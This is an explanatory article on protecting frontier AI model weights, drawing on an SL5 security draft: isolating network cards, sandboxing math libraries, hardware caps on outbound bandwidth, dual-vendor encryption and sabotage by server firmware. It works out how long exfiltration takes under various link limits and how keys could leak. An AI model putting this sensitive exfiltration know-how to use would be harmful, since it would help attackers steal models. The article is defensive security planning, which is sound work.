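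To save memory, labs often divide a model's weights among many GPUs, which send each other the missing parts at every training step. The cluster's network cards (NICs) carry this traffic, so a hostile card could collect a large share of the model.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want data to reach the accelerator encrypted, become readable only inside it, and leave encrypted again. The accelerator would have to block the server's access before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting before restoring access. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips that doesn't require customers to trust the CPU. The draft leaves open whether chips with all the required features will arrive in time.

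Until then, a lab can let the cluster NICs handle unencrypted data but give their network no connection to anything outside the cluster. Separate cards can carry storage and outside traffic, and receive only encrypted data. A malicious cluster NIC could then get the weights out only through a second component, and the IOMMU should stop it from writing them to server memory for another card to send.

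### Confining math libraries

A math library such as cuBLAS has the permissions of the program that loads it, so the lab should give that program as few as possible. When a model fits on one server, the program that runs it needs the GPU and the weights but no network. Linux can run that program with no network interface and a short list of permitted system calls. A second program, which doesn't load the vendor's libraries, receives requests from users and passes them to the first as plain text. The slowdown is tiny because only text moves between them.

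This separation fails when a model runs across several servers, because the program itself then needs the network. It often writes instructions directly to the network card's queues without making a system call, so a filter on system calls would miss data that a malicious library sent the same way. The lab has to rely on its network switches to restrict each server to the others on the same job.

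The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets stricter rules for Weight Enclaves, which may run only software that the lab has tested, signed and put on an approved list. It also bans interactive coding there. This would affect researchers' daily work, because they could no longer try quick experiments directly on the most sensitive models.

### A cap on outbound data

All these barriers may fail, so the SL5 draft adds a limit on how fast any data can leave a Weight Enclave. Model weights are far larger than the text a model produces, so a slow link can carry the model's answers while making its weights impractical to steal.

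Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the only link out carries 10 megabits a second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds

or about 18.5 days, if the attacker has the whole link. The same link can carry roughly 312,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. That is enough for about 6,000 people to receive answers at once at 50 tokens a second. If the enclave's outputs need more, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or summarising results inside the enclave.

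Smaller secrets leave much faster:

| What leaves | Assumed size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days |
| A large code repository | 1 gigabyte | 13 minutes |
| A written description of a training method | 100 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.00003 seconds |

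The last row matters because the draft requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too big for the link. A spy who steals one of those disks can decrypt it by getting only its 32-byte key out over the link. The cap therefore offers no real protection for keys and algorithms, and the lab has to keep keys in hardware that the server cannot read.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact bandwidth limit to be set according to the model's size and the threat. Stealing 2 terabytes over a 10-megabit-per-second link takes 18.5 days, which is far too short against the attacker they describe, who can spend years on an operation. To stretch that to two years, the lab would have to cap the link at about 0.25 megabits a second, which is still enough for nearly 8,000 tokens a second. Alternatively, if the lab monitors the 10-megabit link and notices any unexplained traffic above 1% of its capacity,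 a thief who wants to stay hidden needs about five years.

The draft calls for hardware to enforce the cap. A simple part that physically cannot send data faster than the cap is much better than a speed setting in an ordinary switch, because the switch runs vendor firmware that an attacker might control.

The cap would hinder a lab that trains one model across several sites the most. Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves may not connect to each other directly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange disks of training updates once a day, but they concede that such training may be infeasible.

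### Two suppliers in series

The SL5 draft specifies two encryption devices, from different manufacturers, for links between facilities. The first encrypts the data, and the second encrypts the result. If the second device is hostile, it receives only ciphertext. Anything a hostile first device sends still has to pass through the second, although the first could leak a little information by varying the timing of its messages.

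If each device had a one-in-20 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the flaws were independent, both would be flawed in only one case in 400. But the flaws may not be independent, because two manufacturers can use the same chip or open-source encryption library, and a weakness in an algorithm affects every device that uses it. A lab should compare the two devices' SBOMs before assuming that they differ.

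The link also fails if either device fails. If each device works 99.9% of the time, the link works about 99.8% of the time, so yearly downtime doubles from about 9 hours to about 18. Adding spare pairs would help, but the draft does not yet specify how to arrange them.

A lab could use the same arrangement for other devices at the boundary, such as the firewalls around its management network. It doesn't work for GPUs, because a GPU has to compute with the unencrypted weights. Sending the result through another company's GPU wouldn't help, since the first GPU would already have had access to the weights.

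A lab could instead split each matrix of weights *W* into two random-looking parts, *W*₁ and *W*₂, that add up to *W*. Each vendor's chip would multiply one part by the input *x*, and

*W*₁*x* + *W*₂*x* = *Wx*

so neither chip would hold the real weights. But the device that adds the two results could calculate *W* if it also saw enough inputs, and a model has other steps that can't be split so simply. Cryptographers have protocols that close these gaps, but they're far too slow for training a frontier model.

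### Sabotage and loss of service

A component can do great damage without sending anything out. A BMC, for example, can switch off its own server however well the lab isolates its network. Large training jobs usually run in lockstep, so one stopped server can halt thousands of GPUs. Saving the model's state every half hour limits the loss from each stop to about half an hour of work, but that helps little if a BMC keeps rebooting the server. An air gap stops an attacker from sending the firmware a command, but the firmware can be written to act on a certain date.

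Spare machines help only if they don't share the fault that disabled the others. A lab that runs the same baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware on every server could lose all of them at once, so it may be worth keeping some capacity on another maker's servers. Installing each update on a few machines first, and on the rest after a delay, limits how many machines a bad release can disable.

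Corrupted training is harder to notice than an outage. If the lab encrypts and authenticates its traffic before it reaches the network card, the receiving server can detect any change the card makes. GPU firmware and math libraries do the calculations themselves, so the lab has to check their results, for example with Freivalds' test for matrix products. It could also repeat some training steps on another vendor's chips, though rounding differences would hide small changes. If these checks miss sabotage, the lab may approve and deploy the damaged model.
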